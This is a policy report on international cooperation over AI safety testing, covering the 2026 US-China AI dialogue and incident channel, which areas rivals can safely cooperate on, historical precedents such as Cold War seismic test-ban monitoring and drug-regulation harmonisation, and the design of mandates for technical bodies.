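Officials returned to the idea in spring 2026, after Anthropic announced the first Mythos model. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) reports that alarm about Mythos in both capitals led to quiet discussions of an emergency channel. At their Beijing summit in May, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to start a dialogue between their governments, but neither side published an agenda. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of a protocol on best practices to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors", such as criminals and terrorists.

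Expectations for the first round of talks were low. Paul Triolo, a consultant quoted in the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*, thought officials might agree on basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier model. China's commerce ministry confirmed that the talks took place in September, during the eighth round of trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

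During Xi's state visit to Washington later that month, the two governments announced a standing dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. Their wording differed, as *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) shows. The White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and expected the next exchange "by November 2026", while China's State Council called it the AI Dialogue and placed the next exchange "in November 2026". Stan (2026) reports in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the two presidents had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", but the Chinese statement didn't use the term.

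An incident channel could be useful even without a deeper agreement. If an AI agent from one country attacked a bank in the other, a quick explanation might stop officials from treating the attack as an act of war. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told ThePrint that sharing observations and jointly monitoring incidents would be an important starting point. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November* (2026) reported on 17 November that public statements hadn't explained who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

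Before the presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said the dialogue there would share testing methods and create a direct way to warn of serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After the trip, he counted among the main achievements an agreement that no major military operation should start without a human being involved, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That article doesn't mention shared testing methods or a working channel for incident warnings. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports a more general appeal by Xi to coordinate on AI's security risks and keep the technology under human control.

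The November agreement also scores 1. Officials may have exchanged methods in private, and a channel that works well might leave no public record. The presidents expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

### China's own institutions

China isn't a member of the Network. In February 2025, several Chinese research organisations formed the China AI Safety and Development Association, which acts abroad as the country's counterpart to an AI safety institute. The government has also promoted a larger body, the World AI Cooperation Organization, which Premier Li Qiang proposed in July 2025. A year later, as Tanner and colleagues note, 29 countries signed the agreement to establish it. It is provisionally based in Shanghai. Chinese officials describe it as a platform for cooperation on innovation, so it may do little technical work on safety.

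A smaller Chinese project is closer to what the institutes do. In July 2026 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research body, invited organisations worldwide to pool their benchmarks and capacity for evaluating models. Meanwhile, 34 other countries signed an American statement on a pro-growth approach to AI. States can join both camps, but testers may end up with two sets of methods that nobody has compared.

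### New governments or weak design?

The three efforts had different kinds of support, which helps a little in separating politics from design.

| | Trade and Technology Council | Global Partnership on AI | US-China talks of 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent joint staff | None announced | A secretariat and expert centres | None announced |
| Dates for showing results | Ministers' meetings | Yearly summits | None published |
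| Someone who needed the result | None named | None named | None named |
| Political change | Elections on both sides, then a new US government | None that explains the merger | A new US government |
| Highest grade | 2 | 2 | 1 |

Politics can't easily explain what happened to the Global Partnership on AI. Its members agreed to the merger with the OECD in July 2024, six months before the American government changed, and none had walked out. The partnership had staff, money and a yearly meeting, but no government or company needed its reports for other work. The experts who wrote the EU's code of practice had similar support, but they also had a law that imposed duties on companies. Without users who needed its reports, staff and meetings probably weren't enough to keep the partnership independent. Overlap with the OECD is an equally plausible cause, and the two are hard to separate because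 governments could already get advice on AI from the OECD.

Politics better explains the end of the Trade and Technology Council. A body with two members stops when either loses interest, whereas the Network kept meeting after the same change of government. But when Trump took office, the council had already gone more than nine months without a ministerial meeting, its longest gap until then. Its experts had also had 16 months between the roadmap and Leuven to produce a collection of metrics. The new government can't explain the gap in meetings, though weak demand or a shortage of available staff could. Officials may also have held back because they expected a new government. No public evidence shows which of these mattered most.

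The American and Chinese experts could have worked together. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) reports that researchers from the two countries collaborate more than those of any other pair, and that China has been the most frequent foreign partner of American AI safety researchers since 2017. The obstacle was between the governments. In *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, one official said he had urged Trump's incoming team to continue the dialogue, but that it "didn't seem particularly interested". The Asia Society analysis instead mainly blames how the American side staffed the channel.

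Both explanations may be right. Permanent officials could have kept contacts and papers ready for a successor, but they couldn't have held a meeting that the president's team didn't want. A new model revived interest in 2026 before anyone had fixed the design, which suggests that politics decided when the two sides talked. Politics explains less about the period before January 2025, when the Biden administration had eight months to hold a second round but didn't.

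The new dialogue has a more regular setting. The trade consultations had already reached their eighth round, and Bessent is senior enough to speak for the president. But AI talks now depend on trade relations. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that disputes over AI chips and export controls remained open, and the American government had tightened its chip rules three days before the Shenzhen meeting. *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the September summit also ended without a formal AI agreement.

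### What can rivals safely work on?

Even willing governments need a subject that their security officials will accept. Bucknall and colleagues weigh four risks of joint research on AI safety:

- It could make AI more capable everywhere, as a side effect.
- It could help the rival more than the country that shares its knowledge.
- It could reveal other secrets. To judge whether AI could attack a country's computer networks, for instance, researchers may need to know where those networks are weak.
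- It could give a partner the chance to do harm, such as hiding a backdoor in shared software.

They then consider four areas of work, and judge verification and protocols easier to cooperate on than infrastructure and evaluations. Verification means checking a claim, for example that a company used no more than a stated amount of computing power to train a model. A rival learns little from a check that only confirms what the other side has already declared. Protocols are written procedures and best practices. They mostly record what all sides already know, so they reveal few secrets.

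Infrastructure is riskier to share because a computing cluster can run harmful projects as well as safety research. Sharing evaluation methods could show a rival how to get better performance from its own models.

Each area contains both safer and riskier work, however, and the examples that Bucknall and colleagues give are far apart.

| Area | Safer work | Riskier work |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Confirming how much computing power a training run used | Sending inspectors into data centres |
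| Protocols | Agreeing on what counts as an AI incident | Writing detailed practices for national security |
| Infrastructure | Sharing general testing software, such as Inspect | Sharing a computing cluster |
| Evaluations | Testing for false or biased content | Testing for the ability to carry out cyberattacks |

The specific task seems a better guide to the risk of cooperation than the area it belongs to. The Network's pilot test was an evaluation, which is one of the areas that Bucknall and colleagues consider harder. But everything in the test was public. It sent public maths questions to a downloadable model, so Chinese testers could have joined without learning anything they couldn't find out alone. An inspector in a data centre, by contrast, could learn about its chips and security systems. The pilot's organisers were friendly governments, so their success doesn't prove that rivals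 would manage the same.

Bucknall and colleagues also leave the benefits of each area to later research. This matters because a project that achieves little can be safe for that very reason. The transatlantic glossary, for example, carried almost none of the four risks, but few people needed it.

Verification has a similar weakness, since a checking method is only useful once there is a promise to check. The United States and China have announced no limit on computing power, but by Bessent's account they have promised to involve humans in major military decisions. To verify that, each side would have to look inside the other's military planning, which would expose the kind of secrets that make rivals refuse. Bucknall and colleagues argue that working on methods early could still build trust in them before an agreement exists. They warn that a partner might build in a way to fake compliance,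 and suggest developing the methods openly and paying outsiders to find flaws. That is easier with software than with chips, whose makers guard their designs.

The case for protocols is stronger because rivals already write them together. The United States and China both vote in SC 42, the global committee for AI standards, and took part in the first, interim International AI Safety Report. Bucknall and colleagues point out that states and companies also use standards to favour their own industries. This is a smaller danger than leaking a way to build weapons.

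The incident channel fits their advice, because officials would mainly need to agree on what counts as an incident, whom to tell and how soon. Sharing testing methods, which Bessent also expected, could be harder. He said he wanted to keep dangerous models from criminals and terrorists. The most important tests for that purpose measure abilities such as hacking, and each side has the most reason to keep those methods secret.

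## What do older technical bodies show about design?

Between 1976 and 1996, American and Soviet scientists worked together on how to detect secret nuclear explosions, a subject at least as sensitive as AI hacking tests. They belonged to the Group of Scientific Experts, which met in Geneva and designed much of the monitoring system for the 1996 treaty banning nuclear tests. Three other precedents bear on the problems of the AI institutes and committees. National measurement institutes publish how far their results differ, drug regulators write testing rules together with industry, and the members of the Biological Weapons Convention tried for a decade to agree on how to verify compliance and failed.

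### Seismologists on both sides of the Cold War

An underground nuclear explosion sends waves through the earth much as an earthquake does, and distant monitoring stations have to tell the two apart. In 1963 nobody could do this reliably enough, so the treaty signed that year banned nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water but allowed them underground.

In 1958, scientists from East and West outlined a network of about 170 monitoring posts, but nobody built it. After another meeting of experts in 1973, two young Swedish researchers, Hans Israelsson and Ola Dahlman, concluded that occasional meetings would never lead to anything concrete, as Console recounts in *The GSE Story* (2025). Sweden proposed a standing group in April 1976. Countries already active in this research supported the proposal, according to *Canada's Role in International Seismological Verification of a Comprehensive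 Test Ban* (1976), a paper from the Canadian government's Earth Physics Branch. The disarmament conference in Geneva created the group that July.

The group's task was to specify the stations, the links between them and the centres that would process their data. In *How Can Science Support a Process Towards a World Free of Nuclear Weapons?*, Dahlman (2013), who chaired the group from 1983, writes that states limited it to seismic methods for political reasons. Its work did not replace treaty negotiations or commit states to starting them, so a government could send experts without conceding anything. The United States, the Soviet Union, both German states, India and Pakistan all took part in the first two years.

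By March 1978 the members had a basic design. More than 50 stations would send a short summary of every signal, including its arrival time and strength, and supply the full recording only on request. The treaty's monitoring system still broadly follows this design.

The members adopted their reports by consensus, but they limited what they had to agree on. In the group's third report to the Conference on Disarmament (1984), they agreed on the main text and the technical instructions, and put summaries of national research in appendices that reflected only each country's view. Three of the five study groups also had joint leaders, one scientist from the Soviet bloc and one from a Western country, according to a progress report to the Conference on Disarmament (1986).

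Agreement was still slow. After eight years, the group reported little progress on standard station equipment. Fifteen months after its first global test, it hadn't finished the report on the results because of "considerable redrafting".

### What three global tests exposed

*NORSAR and the Nuclear Test Ban*, by Ringdal, Mykkeltveit and Kværna, gives the most detailed account of the tests. It is a history of the Norwegian seismological institute where all three worked. Ringdal was also the group's scientific secretary throughout its existence.

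| Test | Participants | Data and processing | What the test exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| October to December 1984 | 75 stations in 37 countries | Signal summaries, with centres in Moscow, Stockholm and Arlington, Virginia | Equipment and procedures needed more work, especially standardisation |
| April to June 1991 | 60 stations in 34 countries | Summaries and recordings, with a fourth centre in Canberra | The final system should have a single centre |
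| January 1995 to early 2000 | 60 countries, with 43 primary and 90 auxiliary stations by the end | Continuous data from primary stations, with one centre in Arlington | The whole system could work, at a cost of about $30 million a year for the centre |

Politics limited the group's first test. Soviet officials wanted to move in small steps, and for years Soviet experts did not attend technical workshops outside Geneva. In the 1986 progress report, some delegations described the group's work as "organically linked" to progress on a treaty, while others thought that issue was outside its technical responsibilities. That July, with Mikhail Gorbachev in power, the Soviet ambassador proposed using full recordings much more widely. The group redesigned the system by 1989 and tested the new version in 1991.

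The second test also showed that the software was inadequate. A data centre receives thousands of signals and has to work out which ones came from the same event. The older method guessed a location and searched for matching signals. Norwegian researchers had developed an alternative that lays a grid over the globe and calculates when waves from each grid point would reach each station. If enough stations recorded a signal at the predicted times, the method reports an event at that point. The third test used an extended version of this method.

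These tests led directly to the treaty's monitoring system. In December 1993 the conference decided that its negotiators would take the group's work into account. They drew the 50 primary seismic stations largely from those in the third test and asked the group to propose the auxiliary ones. By contrast, the experts had little shared experience with detecting radioactive particles or sound waves in the air and oceans, so they first had to establish what these methods could do. North and Stead report that the system's data centre in Vienna took over from the one in Arlington on 20 February 2000.

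The data centre locates and describes events, but the negotiators left each member state to decide the political question of whether an event was a nuclear test. This means the centre doesn't have to accuse a government of cheating, although countries with few experts may find it hard to judge.

The seismic system scores 4 on the 0-to-4 scale because it operates, even though the treaty has not entered into force. In late 2021, eight of the 44 countries whose ratification is required had still not ratified. By then, the monitoring network had detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests.

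Several features of the group could suit AI. Dahlman credits its long mandate, its freedom to choose its leaders and its link to a political body, which made it easier for states to invest in stations and tests. The group had two chairmen in 20 years, and the first served until his death. The Network, by contrast, changed its leading country after about a year. The group's repeated tests also mattered, because each one used what members had learned from the last.

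Most of the events in the first test were natural earthquakes, so rivals could also practise without revealing much about their weapons. AI testers can practise in a similar way using public questions and downloadable models.

The analogy with AI testing is limited first by access. An explosion in Kazakhstan shakes the ground in Norway, where seismologists can record it without a company's permission, but testing an unreleased AI model requires access that its developer can refuse. The seismologists also had time, because the waves they measured obeyed the same physics in 1996 as in 1976, even though their computers improved enormously. A group that spent eight years on its first global test of AI models would be testing something quite different from what its founders had in mind.

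### Measuring the same thing in different places

Even the seismologists' measurements could mislead. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1974 to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons, and some Americans suspected that Soviet tests exceeded this limit. But the rock under the American test site in Nevada absorbs more of an explosion's energy than the rock under the Soviet site in Kazakhstan, so Soviet tests looked larger than American tests of the same yield. In 1988 each country let the other measure an explosion at its test site. The two explosions had similar yields, but the same Norwegian station registered a magnitude of 5.1 for the American explosion and 6.9 for the Soviet one. Ringdal and colleagues report that the two countries no longer disputed yields after this exercise.

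National measurement institutes, which maintain units such as the kilogram and the volt, routinely look for discrepancies between their measurements. In October 1999, the directors of institutes from 38 countries signed a mutual recognition arrangement under the International Committee for Weights and Measures (CIPM, from its French name). They wanted each country to accept the others' calibration certificates, and needed evidence that their laboratories' measurements agreed.

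In a typical comparison, one institute sends an object, such as a one-kilogram weight, from laboratory to laboratory. Each laboratory measures it and submits a value with its uncertainty before seeing anyone else's result. If a value looks odd, the coordinator asks the laboratory to check for numerical errors but doesn't reveal how far off the value is or in which direction. The institutes then publish each laboratory's name and its deviation from a reference value in a public database.

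In the AI pilot, by contrast, the American and Singaporean teams worked together to find the causes of the gap between their scores. This was a good way to learn, but Singapore's corrected score no longer shows how well two independent teams agree.

Laboratories often judge whether two results agree by calculating a normalised difference:

E = |x₁ − x₂| / √(U₁² + U₂²)

Here x₁ and x₂ are the two results, and U₁ and U₂ are their 95% uncertainties. A value above 1 signals disagreement. The following calculation for the pilot's school maths test, GSM8K, is this report's own. The British team scored 94.8 ± 0.6 and the American team 96.4 ± 0.5. If the ± figures are 95% uncertainties, then

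E = 1.6 / √(0.6² + 0.5²) ≈ 2.0

and the two results clearly disagree. If the figures are standard errors, the 95% uncertainties are about twice as large. E is then about 1.0, which is borderline.

They are probably standard errors. GSM8K has 1,319 test problems. If the British team used all of them, the standard error of its score is √(0.948 × 0.052/1,319), or 0.6 percentage points. The same formula gives 0.5 for the American score. If these are standard errors, comparing Singapore's original score of 89.9 with the American score gives an E of about 3.4, and comparing its repaired score of 96.2 gives only 0.1.

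The formula also assumes that the two results have independent errors, but they don't, because the teams gave the same problems to the same model. A set that happens to contain many hard problems lowers both scores, so it can't explain a gap between them. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the uncertainty of the difference falls from about 1.5 points to 1.1, and E rises to almost 1.5. The gap amounts to about 21 problems, and the teams could have done a better check by comparing the two runs problem by problem.

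AI institutes could publish such comparisons today for downloadable models, which stay the same once an institute has a copy. A model that runs only on a company's servers is less like a kilogram weight, because the company may update it between two tests, withdraw it, or restrict what testers publish. Comparisons of physical standards can also take years, by which time many AI models would be out of date.

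A harder problem is deciding what the laboratories should measure. A steel block 100 millimetres long grows by about a thousandth of a millimetre when it warms by one degree, so engineers agreed long ago to state lengths at 20°C. AI testers have no such convention for prompts, tools or the number of attempts. In the pilot's reading test, three prompting strategies gave three different scores.

### Drug rules that regulators have to use

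In the 1980s, a company that had tested a drug for the American market often had to repeat some of the tests for Europe or Japan. In 1990, drug regulators and industry associations from Europe, Japan and the United States founded what is now the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH) to remove this duplication.

At the ICH, experts from regulators and industry first agree on a technical text. The regulators then turn it into a draft guideline, publish it for comment in their own countries and revise it. After adopting the final version, they put it into practice at home. Companies therefore help write the guidelines and can slow the early stages, but only regulators vote on final adoption.

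Regulators disagreed about how long a company should test a new drug on dogs or other non-rodents before people take it for long periods. European regulators accepted six months, while American ones generally wanted twelve. Experts reviewed past studies to see what the longer tests had found that shorter ones missed, and in 1998 the ICH settled on nine months for most drugs. The midpoint isn't necessarily the safest length, but it let a company run one study for Europe, the United States and Japan.

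Members have a duty to implement the guidelines they adopt. Before joining, a regulator must already apply three core guidelines, which cover clinical trials, the manufacture of active ingredients and how long drugs stay stable in storage. The duty has limits. The American regulator, for example, publishes the guidelines as non-binding guidance. The Network's founding members accepted no such duty.

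Drug companies own their products and guard their secrets, as AI companies do, but they can't sell a new drug until a regulator has seen the test data and approved it. Few governments have a comparable power over AI models, so private ownership alone doesn't explain why AI testers find access difficult. The ICH founders had also run national approval systems for decades, so they were harmonising rules that companies already had to follow.

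Shared rules are also easier to set for drugs than for AI models, because a tablet has the same composition in Osaka and Boston, whereas a developer can change a model's behaviour overnight with new instructions or safeguards. The ICH is also slow, and its latest revision of the clinical trial guideline took from 2019 to January 2025. In that time, AI models went from writing short, unreliable texts to being able to write working software.

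### An expert report that led to no treaty

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons but has no system for checking compliance. The Soviet Union joined it and then ran a large secret weapons programme, which Russia acknowledged in 1992.

In 1991 the member states asked a group of government experts to examine possible verification measures from a scientific and technical standpoint, preferably by the end of 1993. The group assessed 21 measures, including declarations, satellite images, interviews and sampling inside facilities, and delivered its report in September 1993. The experts concluded that no single measure would be enough, but that some combinations could strengthen the convention. The report scores 2 as a published set of findings.

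Negotiations on a binding protocol began in 1995 and were meant to finish before a review conference in November 2001. Tibor Tóth, a Hungarian diplomat who had also chaired the expert group, offered a compromise text of about 200 pages in March 2001. In July the American government rejected both the text and the general approach. It argued that the protocol wouldn't catch cheats and would endanger the secrets of companies and of its own defence programmes. Other governments also objected, for example to export controls, but their objections didn't end the talks. The negotiators worked by consensus and dispersed in August without a protocol. The convention's members didn't set up another working group with verification in its mandate until 2022.

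The biological weapons talks did not produce a treaty, even though they had several of the features that Dahlman credits for the seismologists' success. The first expert group had a technical mandate, the talks were linked to a political body, and the same chairman served throughout. The experts also met their deadline.

One difference is that the seismologists built a working system and ran it around the world. Several governments held trial inspections of biological facilities, but the negotiators never ran a joint global test. When the Americans said that inspections would reveal too much and detect too little, nobody had shared data to answer either objection. But such data might not have changed the outcome, since the US Senate had refused to ratify the nuclear test ban in 1999 despite two decades of seismic preparation.

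Nuclear tests were also easier to verify than biological weapons work. Stations can detect a nuclear explosion from thousands of kilometres away, but the same tank can grow bacteria for a vaccine or a weapon, so inspectors would have had to enter laboratories and judge what the staff intended.

Tests of dangerous AI abilities are closer to biology than to seismology, because a model that finds flaws in software can help a company repair them or a criminal exploit them, and the evidence is on a private company's computers. But an AI tester can send questions to a model and read the answers without learning how the developer built it, while an inspector can't examine a vaccine plant without seeing some of its equipment. This difference could make companies' objections easier to meet, although the answers may be dangerous to share. An inspected factory also usually keeps its main equipment for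 years, whereas a developer may replace a model a few months after a test.

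## Do mandates cause results, or do states grant them only when they already agree?

The seismologists in Geneva and the biological weapons experts worked under similar arrangements, but only the seismologists' work became part of a treaty. Governments may have wanted a test ban more than they wanted inspectors in their laboratories. If so, a strong mandate could be a sign that states already agree rather than a cause of results, and copying it would achieve little where they disagree.

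### The selection argument

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, raised this doubt about treaties in general. They argued that states choose their treaties and rarely spend years negotiating rules they expect to break, so most treaties require only modest changes from what members would have done anyway. They were replying to researchers who had found that states usually keep to their treaties even when nobody punishes violations, and had concluded that punishment mattered little.

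They compare this to a school board member who wants to know whether cutting rehearsals harms school orchestras. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district, which has cut rehearsals by 75%, and fifteen in a district that has not. The orchestras in both make few mistakes, so she concludes that rehearsals don't matter. But the orchestras that rehearse less may have switched to easier music, such as Haydn instead of Mahler.

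A treaty's "depth of cooperation" is how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. SALT II, an arms agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union, had little depth because both sides could comply while the total number of nuclear weapons grew by 50 to 70%. Depth is hard to measure because nobody can observe what states would have done without the treaty.

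In these examples, selection makes enforcement look unnecessary even though it is useful. Selection can also make a useless feature look effective. Suppose members agree on the main issues in 50 of 100 technical bodies. Of the bodies whose members agree, 80% deliver something usable, compared with 20% of the others. Suppose also that mandates make no difference to delivery, but states are more willing to grant strong ones when they agree.

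| Members | Strong mandates | Of these, bodies that deliver | Weak mandates | Of these, bodies that deliver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agree | 40 | 32 | 10 | 8 |
| Disagree | 10 | 2 | 40 | 8 |
| All | 50 | 34 (68%) | 50 | 16 (32%) |

Someone who sees only the bottom row would conclude that a strong mandate more than doubles the chance of success. In general, the false effect is

(success rate with agreement − success rate without it) × (share of strong mandates with agreement − share of weak mandates with agreement)

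which here is 0.6 × 0.6, or 36 percentage points. The bias can also run the other way. States that distrust each other may give a body more independence because they need a referee, and strong mandates would then go to the hardest problems and look less useful than they are.

The same doubt applies to the AI bodies. JTC 21, the European standards committee, got its strong mandate from governments that were about to pass a common law, while the Network's members agreed on little that was controversial. Comparing the EU's code of practice with its AI standards partly tests whether agreement explains the results. The same political agreement lay behind both, so it can't easily explain why the code came out so much closer to its deadline than the first standard did, although differences in difficulty might. But the British institute temporarily lost early access to American models while its own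 mandate stayed the same, which suggests that results depend on more than the mandate.

### Evidence from larger samples

With more organisations, researchers can try to compare bodies whose members agree to a similar extent. The most relevant attempts are Gray's *Life, Death, or Zombie?* (2018), Lall's *Beyond Institutional Design* (2017), and *Decision-making in international organizations* (2021) by Sommerer, Squatrito and colleagues. These studies define success very differently.

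| | Gray | Lall | Sommerer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample | 70 economic organisations, 1948–2013 | 53 organisations, mostly in development, aid, health, education and the environment | 30 global and regional organisations, 1980–2011 |
| Measure of success | The organisation meets, and its members trade at least as much as their economies and locations predict | Ratings by five donor governments for results, cost-effectiveness and responsiveness | Growth in the number of decisions by the main body of member states |
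| Features tested | Staff quality, measured indirectly, and independence in practice | Independence in practice and on paper | Majority voting, powers of independent bodies, and access for outsiders |

About 52% of the organisations Gray studied were alive, 10% were dead and 38% were "zombies", which kept operating but made no progress towards their goals. Zombies often rename themselves to try to revive. The Network also changed its name, but it published its first guide seven months later, so the new name alone isn't a sign of decline.

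Gray expected organisations to stay alive if they could attract good staff and let them act. Gray had no direct measure of staff quality, so used a proxy, the hardship pay that the US State Department gives its own employees for living in an organisation's headquarters city. Each additional unit on the hardship scale was associated with about 81% lower odds of being alive (e^−1.64 ≈ 0.19). Organisations whose staff had more independence in practice were more likely to be alive.

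States could have put organisations they expected to fail in unattractive cities, which would again be selection. Gray answers with the case of CARICOM, the Caribbean trade organisation. Its founders chose Georgetown in Guyana to honour the country's prime minister, when Guyana was about as prosperous as other members. The city later became poor and violent, and the organisation struggled to fill senior posts. Because the decline came after the decision, the founders can't have chosen Georgetown because they wanted CARICOM to fail. The city's decline could still have harmed the organisation in ways other than through its staff.

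Little of this applies directly to AI testing. Gray included only organisations with a headquarters and staff, and the Network has neither. Trade between members also depends on far more than the quality of a secretariat. Still, the finding makes it plausible that an AI body would fade if it couldn't compete for specialists, whom AI companies pay much more than governments usually do.

Lall's study is more useful for anyone drafting a mandate, because it separates written rules from practice. Heads of organisations, or their staff, reported whether permanent staff proposed policies, drafted the budget and set the agenda. Lall combined their answers with data on voting and on income from sources other than states to build an index of practice, then built a second index from what the rules required. The correlation between the two was only 0.35.

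Each additional point of independence in practice was associated with a rating 0.11 higher on a scale from 0 to 1. The figure for independence on paper was 0.02, which chance could easily explain. But with only 53 organisations, the data are also compatible with a benefit of about 0.06 from formal rules, so Lall's results don't show that such rules are useless.

The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization and the World Food Programme each have about 4,000 staff, almost universal membership and founding rules that grant considerable independence, but the World Food Programme's staff have more independence in practice. They write its plans and budget, and during the Cold War they pushed through projects in Cuba and Vietnam despite American opposition. At the Food and Agriculture Organization, member states dominate the agenda and nearly always decide by consensus, although its constitution provides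 for votes. Of 50 organisations with comparable ratings, the World Food Programme had the eighth-highest average rating and the Food and Agriculture Organization the fifth-lowest.

States might leave an organisation alone because it performs well, or because they already agree about its work. Lall tested the first possibility by using the technical complexity of an organisation's work to predict its independence, since success is unlikely to have made the work more complex. The link between independence and performance remained. But this method works only if complexity affects performance solely through independence, which Lall concedes nobody can verify. To account for agreement between members, Lall controlled for how similarly they voted in the UN General Assembly, and the link held again. But voting records are a rough measure of agreement, since two governments can vote alike on most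 UN resolutions and still disagree about who should test an AI model.

Lall's results are somewhat encouraging for small bodies. Staff size had no clear link with the ratings, and one of the best performers, the Private Infrastructure Development Group, had nine member states and fewer than fifty staff. Lall also found that technical work protects independence, because governments struggle to see who would gain or lose from a proposal. This protection may be weaker in AI testing. In September 2026, American officials didn't need to understand the British institute's tests to ask companies to withhold their models.

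Sommerer and colleagues give formal rules more credit, especially voting rules. They compared each organisation's output with its own past, so that a whaling commission making a dozen decisions a year didn't look worse than the EU making hundreds. On their index of long-term output, 1 means output matches the organisation's past average. Moving from little majority voting to a moderate amount (from the lowest quarter of their sample to the highest) was associated with an increase of 0.14. Giving independent bodies more power was associated with a decrease from 1.14 to 1.02 on a similar short-term index.

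The effect of giving businesses, scientists and campaigners access depended on the voting rules. A large increase in access was associated with a fall of 0.17 in long-term output where each state had a veto, but a rise of 0.24 where majority voting was most extensive. Sommerer and colleagues suggest that outsiders bring expertise and resources, which do little good if one state can block the decision. If the same holds for technical bodies, inviting more AI companies and civil society groups to the Network would not speed it up while its members decide by consensus.

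Comparing each organisation with its own past controls for lasting differences in how well members get along, but not for changes in their relations. States may adopt majority voting just when they start to trust each other. The effect of voting on its own was also no longer statistically significant without the adjustment for events that affect all organisations in a given year.

The measure is a bigger problem for technical bodies, because it counts a vague declaration and a detailed rule equally. An AI network that issued ten statements of principle a year would score higher than one that spent the year developing a dependable test. This may also partly explain why independence helped in Lall's study while delegated power reduced output here. Lall measured how donors judged results and looked at independence in practice, whereas Sommerer and colleagues counted states' decisions and looked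 at formal powers.

### What governments asked for in autumn 2026

On 22 September 2026, the Dutch government published a joint call by leaders and ministers of 21 countries and the European Commission, including those of Germany, Canada, Norway, Australia and Singapore. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, they asked for three things:

- AI companies should have to test models before release and let qualified outside experts assess them, with enough access to judge the risks.
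- Governments should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure that every region has access to trusted evaluation.
- UN members should build on existing mechanisms and consider a new body to set standards, verify compliance and call states together when AI passes agreed thresholds.

The United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India did not sign. The signatories therefore lacked at least four of the Network's ten members, including the United States and the United Kingdom. The leading developers are in the United States and China, and they would bear most of the cost of mandatory tests.

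This pattern roughly fits the argument that states grant mandates only when they already agree. EU law already requires developers of the most advanced models to evaluate them, so EU governments could support mandatory testing without changing much at home. It would mean more change for Canada or Australia, though neither would have to hold back a product as valuable as OpenAI's or Anthropic's.

Seven weeks later, nine governments and nine companies signed a different text in Paris. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists the governments as Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The companies include Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, but not Google or Meta. The United States, China and India stayed out again.

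The signatories promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. They also agreed to publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format and to create a public repository that could hold testing tools and results. These would add to what the Network had done, since its members had not even settled how flexible a report template should be. Developers committed to having ways to shut down models under their control, including during training and internal use.

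The text on access is much weaker than the September call. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and in a way "consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A promise to continue existing practices has almost no depth in Downs and colleagues' sense. The signatories will also explore whether a mechanism for cooperating on incidents would help.

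France, Japan and the United Kingdom, which had not joined the stronger text, signed this milder one. They may have found mandatory tests too demanding, but the United Kingdom and France may also have had other reasons. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, had said in September that he wanted to broker a global agreement himself during the United Kingdom's G20 presidency, and France may have preferred to wait for the meeting in Paris.

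On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). He can set that target, but only states can give an overseer what it would need.

| | September call | Paris declaration | Guterres's call |
|---|---|---|---|
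| Task | Mandatory tests before release, and possibly a new body | A common evaluation framework, a repository and incident reporting | A global framework with independent oversight |
| Date | None reported | None | Within a year |
| Staff | None reported | None for the joint work | Up to states |
| Money | None reported | None | Up to states |
| Access to models | Enough for outside experts to judge the risks | Where appropriate, in line with existing practice | Up to states |

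The September call and the Paris declaration each score 1. Guterres's call has no grade because states haven't agreed to it.

A year would be very fast, since the international nuclear agency that President Eisenhower proposed in December 1953 took more than three and a half years to come into being, in July 1957. The UN's Global Dialogue in July 2026 was the first meeting of all its members devoted to AI governance, according to the European Union's *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026). Campaigners had wanted to move even faster, and the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* urges governments to agree by the end of 2026 on uses or behaviours of AI that no one may allow, with robust enforcement. Less than four weeks before that deadline, neither the September call nor the Paris declaration sets any such limits.

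### The case for an inspectorate

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sends inspectors to check that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons. In 2023, OpenAI's leaders suggested that the most powerful AI projects would eventually need a similar authority that could inspect systems, restrict how companies use them and require audits. The new body proposed in the September call would do part of this work.

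Supporters argue that no company or country will slow down for safety if it suspects that rivals won't. Each needs proof of what the others are doing, and inspectors can't provide it if companies can refuse them entry. A permanent body would also keep its staff and knowledge when governments change, and a foreign government would find it harder to end the body's access by asking two companies to withdraw it.

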